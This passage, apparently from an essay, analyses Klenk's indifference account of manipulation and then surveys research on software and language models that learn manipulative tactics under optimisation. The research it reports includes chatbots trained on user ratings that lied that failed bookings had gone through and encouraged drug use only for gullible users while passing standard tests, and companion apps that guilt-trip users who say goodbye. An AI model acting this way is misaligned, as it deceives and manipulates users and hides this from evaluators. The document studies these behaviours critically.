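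The comparison helps explain how a manipulator can use good arguments, since bullshit can be true. Klenk adds that neither bullshit nor manipulation depends on what people expect from each other. The philosopher Don Fallis has suggested that deception is possible only where people expect the truth. Lovers, parents and bantering friends often don't expect each other to give reasons, but Klenk thinks they can still manipulate one another. In his view, the context affects whether the manipulation is wrong, but not whether it counts as manipulation.

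Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter looks at the facts when they affect whether he can get away with what he is saying. So someone who checks her figures only because journalists will check them too may still be indifferent to the truth. Klenk needs a similar qualification about reasons, because the vote-seeking politician takes great care to give her voters good ones.

### Negligence I and Negligence II

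*Interpersonal Manipulation* is undated but cites the 2021 article. It replaces the word "disregards" with two conditionals, which Klenk hopes will make manipulation easier to test for, perhaps with causal models. He calls them Negligence I and Negligence II. The names are confusing, because a persuader is supposed to satisfy these conditionals and a manipulator to violate them:

- **Negligence I:** if the method had not revealed to S any reasons for doing x, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
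- **Negligence II:** if the influencer had chosen a method, that method would have revealed reasons to S.

Someone manipulates, according to the definition, if and only if she violates Negligence I *or* Negligence II. Elsewhere in the manuscript Klenk says "and".

Negligence I works well in ordinary cases. Suppose a surgeon explains an operation with a diagram because it makes things clear. If the diagram hadn't made things clear, the surgeon would have used something else. The cafeteria manager would have put the salad in the same place whether or not this revealed anything to anyone, so he violates Negligence I and is a manipulator.

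The vote-seeking politician, however, satisfies it. She uses good arguments because her voters respond to them. If her speeches had revealed no reasons, they would have won no votes, and she would have tried something else. She also satisfies Negligence II, since the arguments she chose did reveal reasons. Klenk introduced her as a manipulator whom the trickery account excludes, but his own conditionals also fail to count her as one.

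Klenk noticed a related problem and added Negligence II to solve it. Suppose your only way of influencing Mr Spock, the logical officer in *Star Trek*, is to send him written proofs. Proofs necessarily reveal reasons to Spock, so Negligence I alone would imply that you could never manipulate him, however sinister your plans were. Klenk thinks this must be wrong.

Negligence II doesn't help. You violate it only if your method reveals no reasons, and every method you can use on Spock reveals some. You don't violate Negligence I either, which is about what you would have done if a proof had revealed nothing to him. We have supposed that this is impossible, and on the standard theory, such a conditional is trivially true if it starts from an impossibility. So you still can't manipulate Spock, whether the definition says "or" or "and".

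Negligence II also applies to people it shouldn't. A doctor might carefully explain to a patient why he needs a new drug without realising that his hearing aid is switched off. Her method reveals nothing to him, so she violates Negligence II. If the definition uses "or", this makes her a manipulator.

If "or" were changed to "and", the definition would still count her as a manipulator, because she violates Negligence I too. Her explanation revealed no reasons and she chose it, so it is false that she would have chosen something else if it had revealed none. She might have chosen differently if she had *known* that it revealed none, so Klenk would do better to make his conditionals about what the influencer believes. With "and", anyone whose method happened to reveal reasons would also satisfy Negligence II and so not count as a manipulator, even if he would gladly have used any other method.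 Klenk has said since 2020 that such a person can be a manipulator.

Perhaps Klenk meant the converse of Negligence II, that if a method had revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen it. The two conditionals would then resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's conditions for knowledge, that someone who knows a thing would not have believed it if it were false and would have believed it if it were true. The politician would violate this converse, because she would drop a good argument as soon as it stopped winning votes. But a doctor who knows three clear ways to explain a drug and uses only one would violate it too.

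### The Headspace test

The 2021 article contains a simpler test, applied to the "Mindful Moments" messages that the meditation app Headspace sends its users. Klenk suggests asking whether the designers would have chosen these messages if the messages had not revealed to users any reasons for being mindful. If the answer is "no", for instance because the designers introduced them to maximise engagement, he writes that the messages are manipulative.

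This appears to be backwards. Designers who only wanted engagement would normally have sent the messages anyway, so their answer would be "yes". Designers who chose the messages because they revealed reasons would be expected to answer "no". Klenk's answer also conflicts with his explanation earlier in the article that the typical manipulator would have used the same method regardless. The accepted manuscript and the published text have the same wording.

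This is presumably a slip, but reversing the answers doesn't fully repair the test. Suppose the designers find that users cancel their subscriptions unless the messages give them real reasons to meditate. The designers would drop any message that didn't, so their answer is "no", even though they care only about subscriptions. They are in the same position as the vote-seeking politician.

Klenk had discussed a similar case in 2020. The nutrition app Cronometer emails new customers saying that people who log at least one activity in their first week usually carry on using the app. Klenk accepts that this gives customers a reason, and that the company may have meant it to. But if giving reasons merely happens to be the most reliable way to get people to act, he thinks it is more accurate to say that the company chooses whatever makes the action most likely. The distinction is sensible, but the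 Headspace question can't be used to tell the two kinds of company apart, since both would answer "no".

A "yes" can be misleading too. Suppose a nurse picks a leaflet about a vaccine because it explains things clearly, but would have picked it even if it had explained nothing, because her brother drew the pictures. The answer in her case is "yes", even though she picked the leaflet because it explained things clearly. What people would have done is therefore only evidence of why they acted.

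### Does the 2024 wording repair these faults?

By 2024 Klenk was calling his account the indifference view. He had dropped the word "carelessness" because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. He now defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, by means that "are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target".

"Disregards" suggests someone who has considered whether her method reveals reasons and decided that it doesn't matter. The new wording would also cover someone who has never thought about it. This change moves the account away from recklessness and towards what lawyers call negligence, and makes it easier to apply to systems that have no attitudes at all.

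This definition avoids some of the earlier faults. The doctor whose patient can't hear her isn't a manipulator, even though she revealed nothing, because she chose to explain the drug to show him why he needs it. The nurse isn't one either, because the definition now concerns why she chose the leaflet, not what she would have done otherwise. If you send Spock a proof because nothing else will persuade him and you want him to hand over his ship, your choice doesn't seem to be explained by a wish to show him reasons, so you can manipulate him after all.

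The politician is still a difficult case because the 2024 definition, read literally, doesn't count her as a manipulator. She does have the purpose of revealing reasons, as a means of winning votes, and this explains why she gives good arguments instead of bad ones. Klenk also asks whether revealing reasons "plays a decisive role" in the choice of means, and with voters like hers it does. This casts doubt on the Spock case as well, because you would choose a valid proof over an invalid one for the same reason.

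Klenk's manuscript suggests a solution when it says that a manipulator never pursues the revealing of reasons "as a final end". If only final ends count, the politician is a manipulator, but so are many honest people. The marketeer with the poster presumably lists the medicine's benefits in order to sell it. Klenk says that he isn't manipulating anyone, but if neither he nor the politician reveals reasons for its own sake, it is hard to see why they should be treated differently.

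A better way to distinguish them is to ask what each would do if a more effective method revealed no reasons. The politician would switch to it immediately, while an honest marketeer would keep to the facts even if a picture of a puppy would sell more medicine. The marketeer treats revealing reasons as a constraint on how he pursues his goal, though it need not be a goal itself.

This reading gives plausible answers in the other cases. Someone who would happily hypnotise Spock if she could is indifferent to his reasons, even if she can only influence him with proofs. The Headspace designers are manipulative if they would replace their messages with emptier ones that kept more subscribers. The doctor isn't a manipulator, because she would keep explaining the drug even if a trick worked better.

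But suppose the politician spends her whole career among rational voters and tells them only things that are true and relevant. Her voters hear exactly what an honest colleague would have told them, yet on this reading she counts as manipulating them, only because of what she would have done in front of a different audience. Calling her manipulative on that basis sounds more like a judgement of her character, which was Baron's subject, than a description of her speeches.

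It would also be hard to establish. Klenk's initial idea for applying the 2024 definition is to compare the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they were concerned with revealing reasons. In the politician's case, the two could be identical speeches.

Mixed motives cause a further problem. Klenk holds that one either manipulates or doesn't, and that only the evaluation of manipulation allows for degrees. But a charity might choose a photograph of a flooded village partly because it shows how bad the flood was and partly because it will make people cry. If either motive alone would have been enough, the wish to show people the facts wasn't decisive, and the charity manipulates. If the charity needed both motives, that wish was decisive, and the charity doesn't manipulate. So a charity that cared more about showing people the facts could count as manipulative when one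 that cared less would not.

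## Is lack of concern necessary, sufficient, or wrong?

Even if Klenk can settle on a wording, he would still be claiming that people manipulate if and only if they influence others without concern for whether their means reveal reasons. The claim would be false if some people influence others without this concern but don't manipulate them, or if some manipulators have it. It is also unclear whether the lack of concern is what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong.

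### Asking, selling and dressing up

A woman running for a lift shouts "Hold the door!" to a stranger inside. She shouts because shouting usually gets people to hold the door. Her shout gives him a reason to hold it, since it tells him that somebody is coming. But Klenk's account is about why she chose to shout, and she has probably never considered whether shouting helps strangers recognise their reasons. Taken literally, the account makes her a manipulator, along with nearly everyone who makes a quick request.

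A defender of the lack-of-concern view could ask what the woman shouting to a stranger to hold the door would do if a less respectful method worked better. This was also the most promising way to deal with the vote-seeking politician. She presumably wouldn't press a button that made the stranger's arm shoot out, so she has some regard for his reasons after all. But a ruder woman who would happily press the button may shout exactly the same words, and it is odd to say that she is manipulating the stranger when all she has done is ask him to hold the door.

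Klenk's 2021 definition is broader still because it covers attempts to influence what people feel as well as what they do. It therefore includes an anaesthetist, who wants her patient to feel nothing and whose method doesn't reveal any reasons for it. Klenk could exclude her by limiting the definition to feelings that people can have for reasons, such as guilt and fear. That wouldn't exclude a father who sings to his daughter because she is afraid of the dark. The song may calm her, but it doesn't show her that the dark is safe.

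Some lies raise a different difficulty for Klenk's account. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes Smith, who is in a foul mood when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but doesn't want a conversation, so he says "No clue!" and the man walks on. Smith doesn't care about showing the man reasons, so on Klenk's account he manipulates him. Cohen thinks Smith only lies to him. In Cohen's view, a manipulator pays at least some attention to how the target's mind works and makes the target part of a scheme, whereas Smith wants nothing to do with the man. If Cohen is right, manipulators may take too much interest in other people's minds rather than too little.

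Klenk himself raises the objection that his account is too broad. He accepts that it invites us to view "very many economic interactions" as manipulative, because sellers don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He does exempt the marketeer with the truthful poster about a medicine. In one of Cohen's examples, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. The company tells customers nothing untrue, but they come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Klenk's account has the advantage of distinguishing these two sellers, but it also counts a greengrocer who polishes her apples as a manipulator, because she is more like the pill company than the marketeer.

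Klenk observes that parents of small children often use whatever is most likely to get something done, because their children don't yet grasp reasons well enough. Parents have no alternative with a baby.

Candidates who dress up for a job interview also count, since they choose their clothes for the impression they will make. Having to wear something doesn't exempt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to an interview. He is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

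### What a neutral concept costs

Klenk replies that "manipulation", as he uses the word, isn't a criticism. Parents who manipulate toddlers often do nothing wrong, and he suspects that much other manipulation is permissible. Allen Wood also uses the word without implying criticism, as do some evolutionary psychologists who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat it as more or less a synonym for "influence". In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen counts many of the small non-rational influences that put people at ease as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

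This answers the complaint that Klenk condemns too many people, but not the complaint that he counts the wrong people as manipulators. The interrogator looking for a bomb is manipulating his prisoner, perhaps justifiably, but the woman who wants the lift isn't manipulating anybody. If we were reluctant to call her manipulative only because the word has a bad reputation, we would be just as reluctant to apply it to the justified interrogator.

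Klenk also relies on such reactions when he uses Adams, who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink, as a counterexample to the covertness thesis. He could say instead that he is proposing an improved concept of manipulation, and that some of our reactions will have to change. But then the Adams example would no longer refute the covertness thesis, because its defenders could propose their own improved concept.

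A morally neutral definition of manipulation also has a practical drawback. If "manipulative" also describes lullabies and polished apples, a regulator who learns that an app is manipulative still has to find out whether anything is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, with a neutral definition, we still need to know what distinguishes the immoral cases.

Neutrality makes it easier for Klenk to accept that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. He comes to this view because of what he calls the demarcation dilemma. If a manipulator hides nothing, his target seems to go along either willingly, in which case it is unclear what is wrong, or unwillingly, in which case he has coerced her. Defenders of the covertness thesis avoid the dilemma by denying that open influence is manipulation. Klenk can't do that, so he suggests that coercion may be manipulation with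 further components, such as the use of force. On this view a mugger manipulates his victims, which sounds odd.

Klenk may not have needed to concede this. Cohen describes a wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. He realises what she is doing and starts pretending that he needs to go out. She realises he is pretending and carries on. They manipulate each other openly, but clearly neither coerces the other. Openness therefore doesn't turn manipulation into coercion, and Klenk could have rejected the dilemma instead of broadening his concept of manipulation to accommodate it.

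### Manipulators who care about reasons

Other people seem to manipulate out of concern. Klenk holds that his account correctly counts Mike's guilt trip as manipulation. But Mike thinks Janice's guilt is appropriate, and he may well believe it shows her something true: that her trip would make two people who love her miserable. This is a reason to stay at home, though perhaps not a strong one. If Mike says he will be sick with fear because he wants Janice to take his fear into account, he isn't indifferent to whether he reveals reasons.

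The best reply is that Mike makes these remarks repeatedly over a whole weekend. Janice presumably learned all she could from them on Friday evening, so if Mike was still making them on Sunday, he was probably no longer trying to inform her. Klenk could add that Mike objects to the trip because he thinks New York is dangerous, but his remarks give Janice no information about how dangerous it is.

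This reply works if Mike would have carried on even when he was sure that Janice understood. But he may think she hasn't understood. Parents sometimes assume that a child who disagrees with them can't have been listening. If Mike repeats himself because he assumes this, he is earnestly trying to get his daughter to appreciate a reason, and he still seems to be guilt-tripping her.

Klenk could say that this earnest Mike isn't a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what that person plans to do is seriously immoral, but taking a holiday in New York isn't. Klenk would also be agreeing with Noggle's 1996 account, which Mike was supposed to be a problem for.

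A sincere zealot is a harder case. Suppose the leader of a small religious group keeps new recruits awake and chanting for three nights because he believes that exhaustion lets people see the truth. He doesn't want their money, and if he thought that sleep helped people to understand, he would let them sleep. He chose his method entirely for the purpose of revealing reasons, so by Klenk's 2024 definition he isn't manipulating them. Yet keeping people awake until they agree with you is clearly manipulation.

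Klenk's own examples may include people like this. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her emotionally. She still resents the media and the left more after reading their posts, and Klenk counts her as manipulated. Some of these radicals may only want attention. Others presumably believe that the media and the left deserve all the resentment they get, and that making people angry is a good way to get them to see this.

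A defender could reply that an honest mistake doesn't make anyone a manipulator. Werner finds it counterintuitive that one person could manipulate another by moving her attitudes toward what both of them, after serious reflection, sincerely consider ideal. The doctor whose patient's hearing aid was off revealed no reasons to him, but she didn't manipulate him. Klenk therefore can't simply require that the method actually reveal reasons.

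But the zealot's mistake is quite different from the doctor's. The doctor would have corrected hers as soon as she noticed the hearing aid, whereas the zealot has never asked himself why people accept what he considers the truth only when they haven't slept. Werner complains that the more egocentrism or lack of diligence distorts someone's idea of what is good for others, the less likely Noggle's 1996 account is to count him as a manipulator. Klenk's account has a similar problem, because it doesn't count a man as a manipulator if he has thoroughly convinced himself that his methods help people see the truth.

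Werner also suggests that failing to try to overcome one's biases may be part of what makes someone manipulative. Klenk could adopt this idea and require influencers to take reasonable care to find out whether their methods reveal reasons. The account would then probably classify the zealot, but not the doctor, as manipulative. But it would become an account of negligence in the ordinary sense, and Klenk would have to say how much care is reasonable.

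### How rival definitions decide these cases

Most of the rival definitions proposed since 2014 refer to something that goes wrong in how the target thinks, feels or chooses. Barnhill's own definition, from 2014, is that manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically or probably not in her self-interest. Whether Mike meets it depends on whether Janice's guilt is excessive and on how much the trip mattered to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four more recent views:

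- Moti Gorin (2018) defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", even if it leaves the target's rational capacities intact.
- Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.
- Robert Noggle (2025) holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including choices against one's own better judgement.
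- Shlomo Cohen (2025), who doubts that a strict definition is possible, holds that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how apt it is to compare it to operating a mechanism. Features that count toward this include getting into the target's head, exploiting her vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having effects she doesn't want and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

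Gorin's definition sounds the most like Klenk's, but the word "deliberately" excludes someone who has never thought about whether her influence tracks reasons. The table applies these four views and Klenk's to the cases above. Its verdicts are inferences from the definitions, except that Cohen himself denies that Smith's lie is manipulation.

| Account | "Hold the door!" | Smith's "No clue!" | The earnest Mike | The sleepless recruits |
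|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klenk (2024) | Yes, read literally | Yes | No | No |
| Gorin (2018) | No | Probably | No | No |
| Renzo (2025) | No | Probably | No | No |
| Noggle (2025) | No | Probably | If Janice's guilt is excessive, or she gives in against her better judgement | If they are led into a mistake |
| Cohen (2025) | No | No | To a considerable degree | To a considerable degree |

Only Klenk has trouble with the woman at the lift, but Gorin and Renzo also have trouble with Mike and the recruits. They require the influencer to intend something to go wrong, and a person who sincerely thinks he is helping doesn't intend that. The zealot's case is therefore an objection to any account that judges an influence by how the influencer sees it. Noggle can more easily count him as a manipulator, but then needs another way to excuse people who cause mistakes innocently.

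The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that definitions like Gorin's and Renzo's leave it unclear which notions of a reason matter, since there are many, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones. Klenk faces the same question. Her parents' fear may be a weighty reason for Janice to cancel if we ask what she owes them, but it may hardly be a reason at all if we ask only what is good for her.

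Cohen's verdicts are probably the most plausible overall. They are also easier for him to reach, because he has no formula that could commit him to a wrong verdict. But without a formula, he can't draw a clear line between people who manipulate and people who don't.

### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers' reactions to these cases may not match other people's. *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication* (Dekker, 2024), a master's thesis that Klenk co-supervised at Delft, tested whether people link manipulation with indifference. Dekker asked 100 Dutch people about a fictitious campaign encouraging households with solar panels to run appliances while the panels produce electricity. Its poster invited them to do their laundry "like your neighbours" when the sun is shining. All participants read that the campaign exploited people's tendency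 to copy others.

Dekker varied whether the campaign came from the Dutch government or an invented energy company. Dekker also varied whether the sender gave no reason for wanting to influence people or explained that shifting their electricity use would reduce the risk of power cuts.

When the campaign gave no reason, participants rated it as more indifferent (3.49 against 3.07 on a five-point scale, p = .043) and more covert (2.86 against 2.46, p = .045), but not significantly more manipulative. Without a reason, the average manipulation rating was slightly higher for the company (3.36 against 3.00) and slightly lower for the government (2.81 against 3.11). Ratings of indifference and manipulation were almost unrelated (r = −.086). Manipulation ratings correlated more strongly with the belief that the campaign bypassed logical thinking and avoided facts (r = .415) than with covertness (r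 = .224) or trickery (r = .207).

Dekker's summary nevertheless lists indifference as an empirically supported determinant of perceived manipulation. That claim rests on an analysis that combined indifference with whether the campaign gave a reason, and the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .071). Given the correlation, a more accurate summary would be that the study found no clear link.

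Dekker also asked participants to define manipulation in their own words, and none of them mentioned indifference. The most common themes were bypassing rationality (19 answers), trickery (18) and steering people's behaviour (12). Some wrote of "consciously" directing or steering people, which suggests that they associate manipulation with intent. Dekker suggests that participants may have left out indifference because they thought of what manipulation involves and not of what it lacks. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't support Klenk's view.

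Other answers are more helpful to him. Seven participants described manipulation in terms of coercion, so treating coercion as a kind of manipulation may be less odd than it sounds. Participants were also divided about whether manipulation is always wrong, with averages close to the middle of the scale (3.02 in the government groups and 3.04 in the company groups). They leaned toward agreeing that it can be acceptable in some circumstances. Few of them, then, seem to think manipulation is wrong by definition.

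The study is a weak test of Klenk's account. Dekker used a convenience sample, in which 42% of participants were aged 18 to 24, and excluded 52 of the original 152 respondents because they couldn't correctly say who was behind the campaign. More importantly, both versions of the campaign appeal to the neighbours because people copy their neighbours, and adding an explanation doesn't change why the campaigners chose that appeal. On Klenk's account, both versions might therefore be manipulative. Dekker also describes the manipulation rating as measuring perceived *intentions* to manipulate, so a participant who thought the campaigners were merely indifferent might have given them a low score even if she agreed with Klenk about what manipulation is.

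### Is indifferent influence wrong?

Klenk's yes-or-no definition doesn't settle whether a particular act of manipulation is wrong. He thinks that depends on whether the act violates norms that call for persuasion in the context. In his view, lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, with no moral residue. The norms for children change with age. A parent may simply distract a two-year-old from the biscuits but probably owes a ten-year-old an explanation. This fits Klenk's account well, because the ten-year-old is much better able to respond to reasons.

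Klenk suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it may be because manipulators disrespect people's ability to respond to reasons, treating them like automatons that sometimes happen to "run on" reasons. He contrasts this with the more demanding view that manipulators fail to respect or care about the other person's ends. On his account, it is acceptable to want people to do something purely because it is good for us, as long as we want them to do it because they see their own reasons for it. Klenk doesn't think that manipulation always reduces autonomy, but he thinks it often will, since people have less opportunity to understand their situation when others don't help them see their reasons.

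But everyone who counts as a manipulator on Klenk's account ignores this ability, including the lovers and the candidate in the suit. If ignoring it is disrespectful in itself, all manipulation is at least slightly wrong, and the lovers' manipulation leaves some moral residue after all. If ignoring it is disrespectful only where people are entitled to persuasion, Klenk needs to explain when and why they are entitled to it. He makes this harder by saying in his manuscript that all manipulators violate norms about legitimate means of influence. It is difficult to see how the lovers could violate those norms and still influence each other legitimately.

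The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one solution to Marcia Baron, who holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, which other considerations can outweigh, as they might in the interrogator's case. In some contexts, perhaps including drama and sport, the presumption fails and the manipulation isn't wrong at all. Klenk could say the same about lovers. But the presumption becomes less plausible as the definition of manipulation becomes broader, since few people would presume that there is something wrong with singing to a frightened child.

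Sophie Gibert (2023) claims that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. A man who panics his sister into lending him money, for example, arguably takes it without her valid consent. A candidate who wears a suit infringes nobody's rights, which would explain why nobody minds. If Gibert is correct, the influencer's indifference isn't what makes manipulation wrong. A precise definition of manipulation also becomes less important, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without one.

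Kind manipulation fits her claim well. In an example from Cohen, Isaac feels worthless because of a minor disability left by a stroke. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that he is proud of his carpentry and fond of her. She asks him for help instead, and he is eager to start. Cohen thinks Nicole has manipulated Isaac by playing on his pride and affection. It is hard to name a right of his that she has infringed, or to see what she has done wrong.

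A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less favourable to Gibert. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems justified, yet it also seems that another way would have been better. Klenk can explain this by saying that Irving ignored Tonya's ability to respond to reasons. Gibert would have to either deny that anything was regrettable or find a right that Irving infringed. She could say that Tonya has a right to make up her own mind without such interference, but this is very close to a right not to be manipulated, and Gibert claimed that the wrong comes from some *other* right.

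Suppose two companies send their customers identical leaflets, which are accurate and clear. One company wants its customers to understand the product. The other doesn't care whether they do. It has found that honesty sells, and it would lie if lying sold more. The second company's customers have been lucky, but it is hard to say how its indifference has wronged them so far.

Friends are different. If a woman discovered that a friend had advised her for years only because he benefited from it, she would probably feel wronged, even though the advice was good. This suggests that indifference is wrong in itself only where people are entitled to concern, as they are from friends and perhaps from doctors. If such an entitlement is a kind of right, Klenk and Gibert could both accept this view.

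## How software comes to influence people in ways nobody chose

A company that sends out honest leaflets only because honesty sells still chooses to send them. An algorithm that keeps whatever works, like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, can end up using pressure or deception even if everyone involved in the service would have refused to choose either.

### Variation and selection

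The designers first choose something to measure, such as how often people open an app, how long they stay or how many of them press a thumbs-up button. They also need different versions to test, so a copywriter might draft ten messages, or a language model might write a new one for every user. The software shows different versions to different people and records the results. It then uses the versions that score best on the chosen measure more often, and in many systems it also generates new versions that resemble them and tests those too.

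People choose the measure and how the versions are generated, but they don't have to choose the winning version or even read it. A guilt trip will win if it is among the versions and scores highest on that measure. It can also develop gradually, because if each round favours replies that are slightly more insistent than average, a polite system can become very insistent without any single step looking alarming.

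The score doesn't record why people respond. Someone who opens an app to see a friend's photographs and someone who opens it because a message made her anxious each count as one open. Klenk worries, in Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), that automation of this kind can lead well-meaning people into manipulation without their noticing. He adds that the bad effects of technology come more often from neglect and ignorance of what a design will do than from bad intentions, which are rarely the cause.

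### An invented example: four notifications

Suppose a social app counts how many days in a row each user has opened it, and calls this count a "streak". The app tests four notifications, each on 10,000 users. All the numbers are made up.

| Notification | Users who opened the app | Open rate |
|---|---|---|
| A plain summary of the day's activity | 400 | 4% |
| A true report of friends' posts | 500 | 5% |
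| "Your friends are waiting", which is false | 650 | 6.5% |
| A countdown to the loss of the streak | 900 | 9% |

From then on, the app sends only the countdown. The test measured what share of people opened the app, and the groups were large enough that even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But it did not measure whether the messages were true or whether people were glad they had opened the app. If the countdown led 300 people to turn off notifications a week later, its score would still be 9%.

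The countdown may be accurate, since the streak really will end at midnight. It pressures users because the app penalizes them for staying away, much as a nagging teenager makes refusing unpleasant. A rule against false messages would therefore not change the result, since it would allow the countdown, which already outperforms the false message.

If the designers excluded the last two messages, the report of friends' posts would be opened most often. The app would get 500 opens from every 10,000 notifications instead of 900, a loss of 44%. Anyone who looked at the table could work this out, but nobody has to look, because the software can automatically send the message that is opened most.

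Somebody presumably wrote the countdown and added it to the list, so it isn't quite true that nobody chose it. That would be truer if a language model had written hundreds of versions that no one read. But a manager chooses the countdown once she has worked out that honest messages would get 44% fewer opens and keeps sending it for that reason.

### Training a chatbot on approval

Language models can go through the same process during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to other language models, which played the users and rated its replies. Training then made replies like the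 well-rated ones more likely and those like the badly rated ones less likely.

The conversations covered four situations. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Others were undecided about trying something harmful for the first time. A third group wanted to book tickets through a tool that failed without them seeing it, and a fourth asked about politics.

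At the start, the model almost always behaved well, and the training could only reinforce replies it happened to produce. Even so, harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and left out the drawbacks when talking to undecided ones. It told customers that failed bookings had gone through, and it agreed with political views, however extreme.

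In that experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated it with only a few such users. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

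One would expect this from the scoring, since most users rewarded good advice and a few rewarded encouragement, and the model got the best total by giving each group what it liked. A designer who read a random sample of the conversations would have found mostly good advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

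Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some situations. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot replaced lying with another dubious tactic, as had happened with the notifications. It began to talk customers out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

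The researchers never rewarded manipulation as such, but they picked situations in which they expected it and prompted the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce these tactics without anyone asking for them, but not how often this happens. Williams and colleagues describe the setup with undecided users as unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and another language model judged most of the results. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but they too are small compared with the models companies now deploy.

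When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while proposing to deceive them. This reasoning is weak evidence of an intention, even though it resembles a well-meaning manipulator's plan, because it may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. Whether a system without a mind can manipulate anyone is a further question.

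### Experiments since 2024

Instructions to be honest may not prevent the problem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users:

- A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- A 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

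The models behaved this way even when their instructions told them to stay truthful, so the optimisation produced the opposite of the stated intention. But the percentages are relative, so the largest could be a rise from a very low level, and the audiences were again simulated.

Optimisation can lead a chatbot to end conversations rather than prolong them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to get more "love" reactions. In the most heavily optimised version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to give these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the training favoured messages that sounded like an ending. In one case the model answered "Bye!" to every message, including gibberish. The developers treated this as an unwanted side effect. The example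 is useful evidence of unintended influence because a company is unlikely to secretly want its chatbot to send users away.

A developer can also produce flattery by pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, especially when users stated their own beliefs. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for our well-being, argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing. This could explain the warmth result, but it is an argument, not an experimental finding. OpenAI withdrew a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, which suggests that the problem also occurs in released products.

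### Chatbots that don't want you to leave

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher in longer conversations.

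De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps reply to a goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o wrote four messages to each chatbot, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost every time.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that the authors class as emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had no such replies. Including it lowers the overall figure to about 31%.

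To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a custom chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines taken from the apps. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these lines or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds spent afterwards (average) | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
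|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and saying "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
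| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

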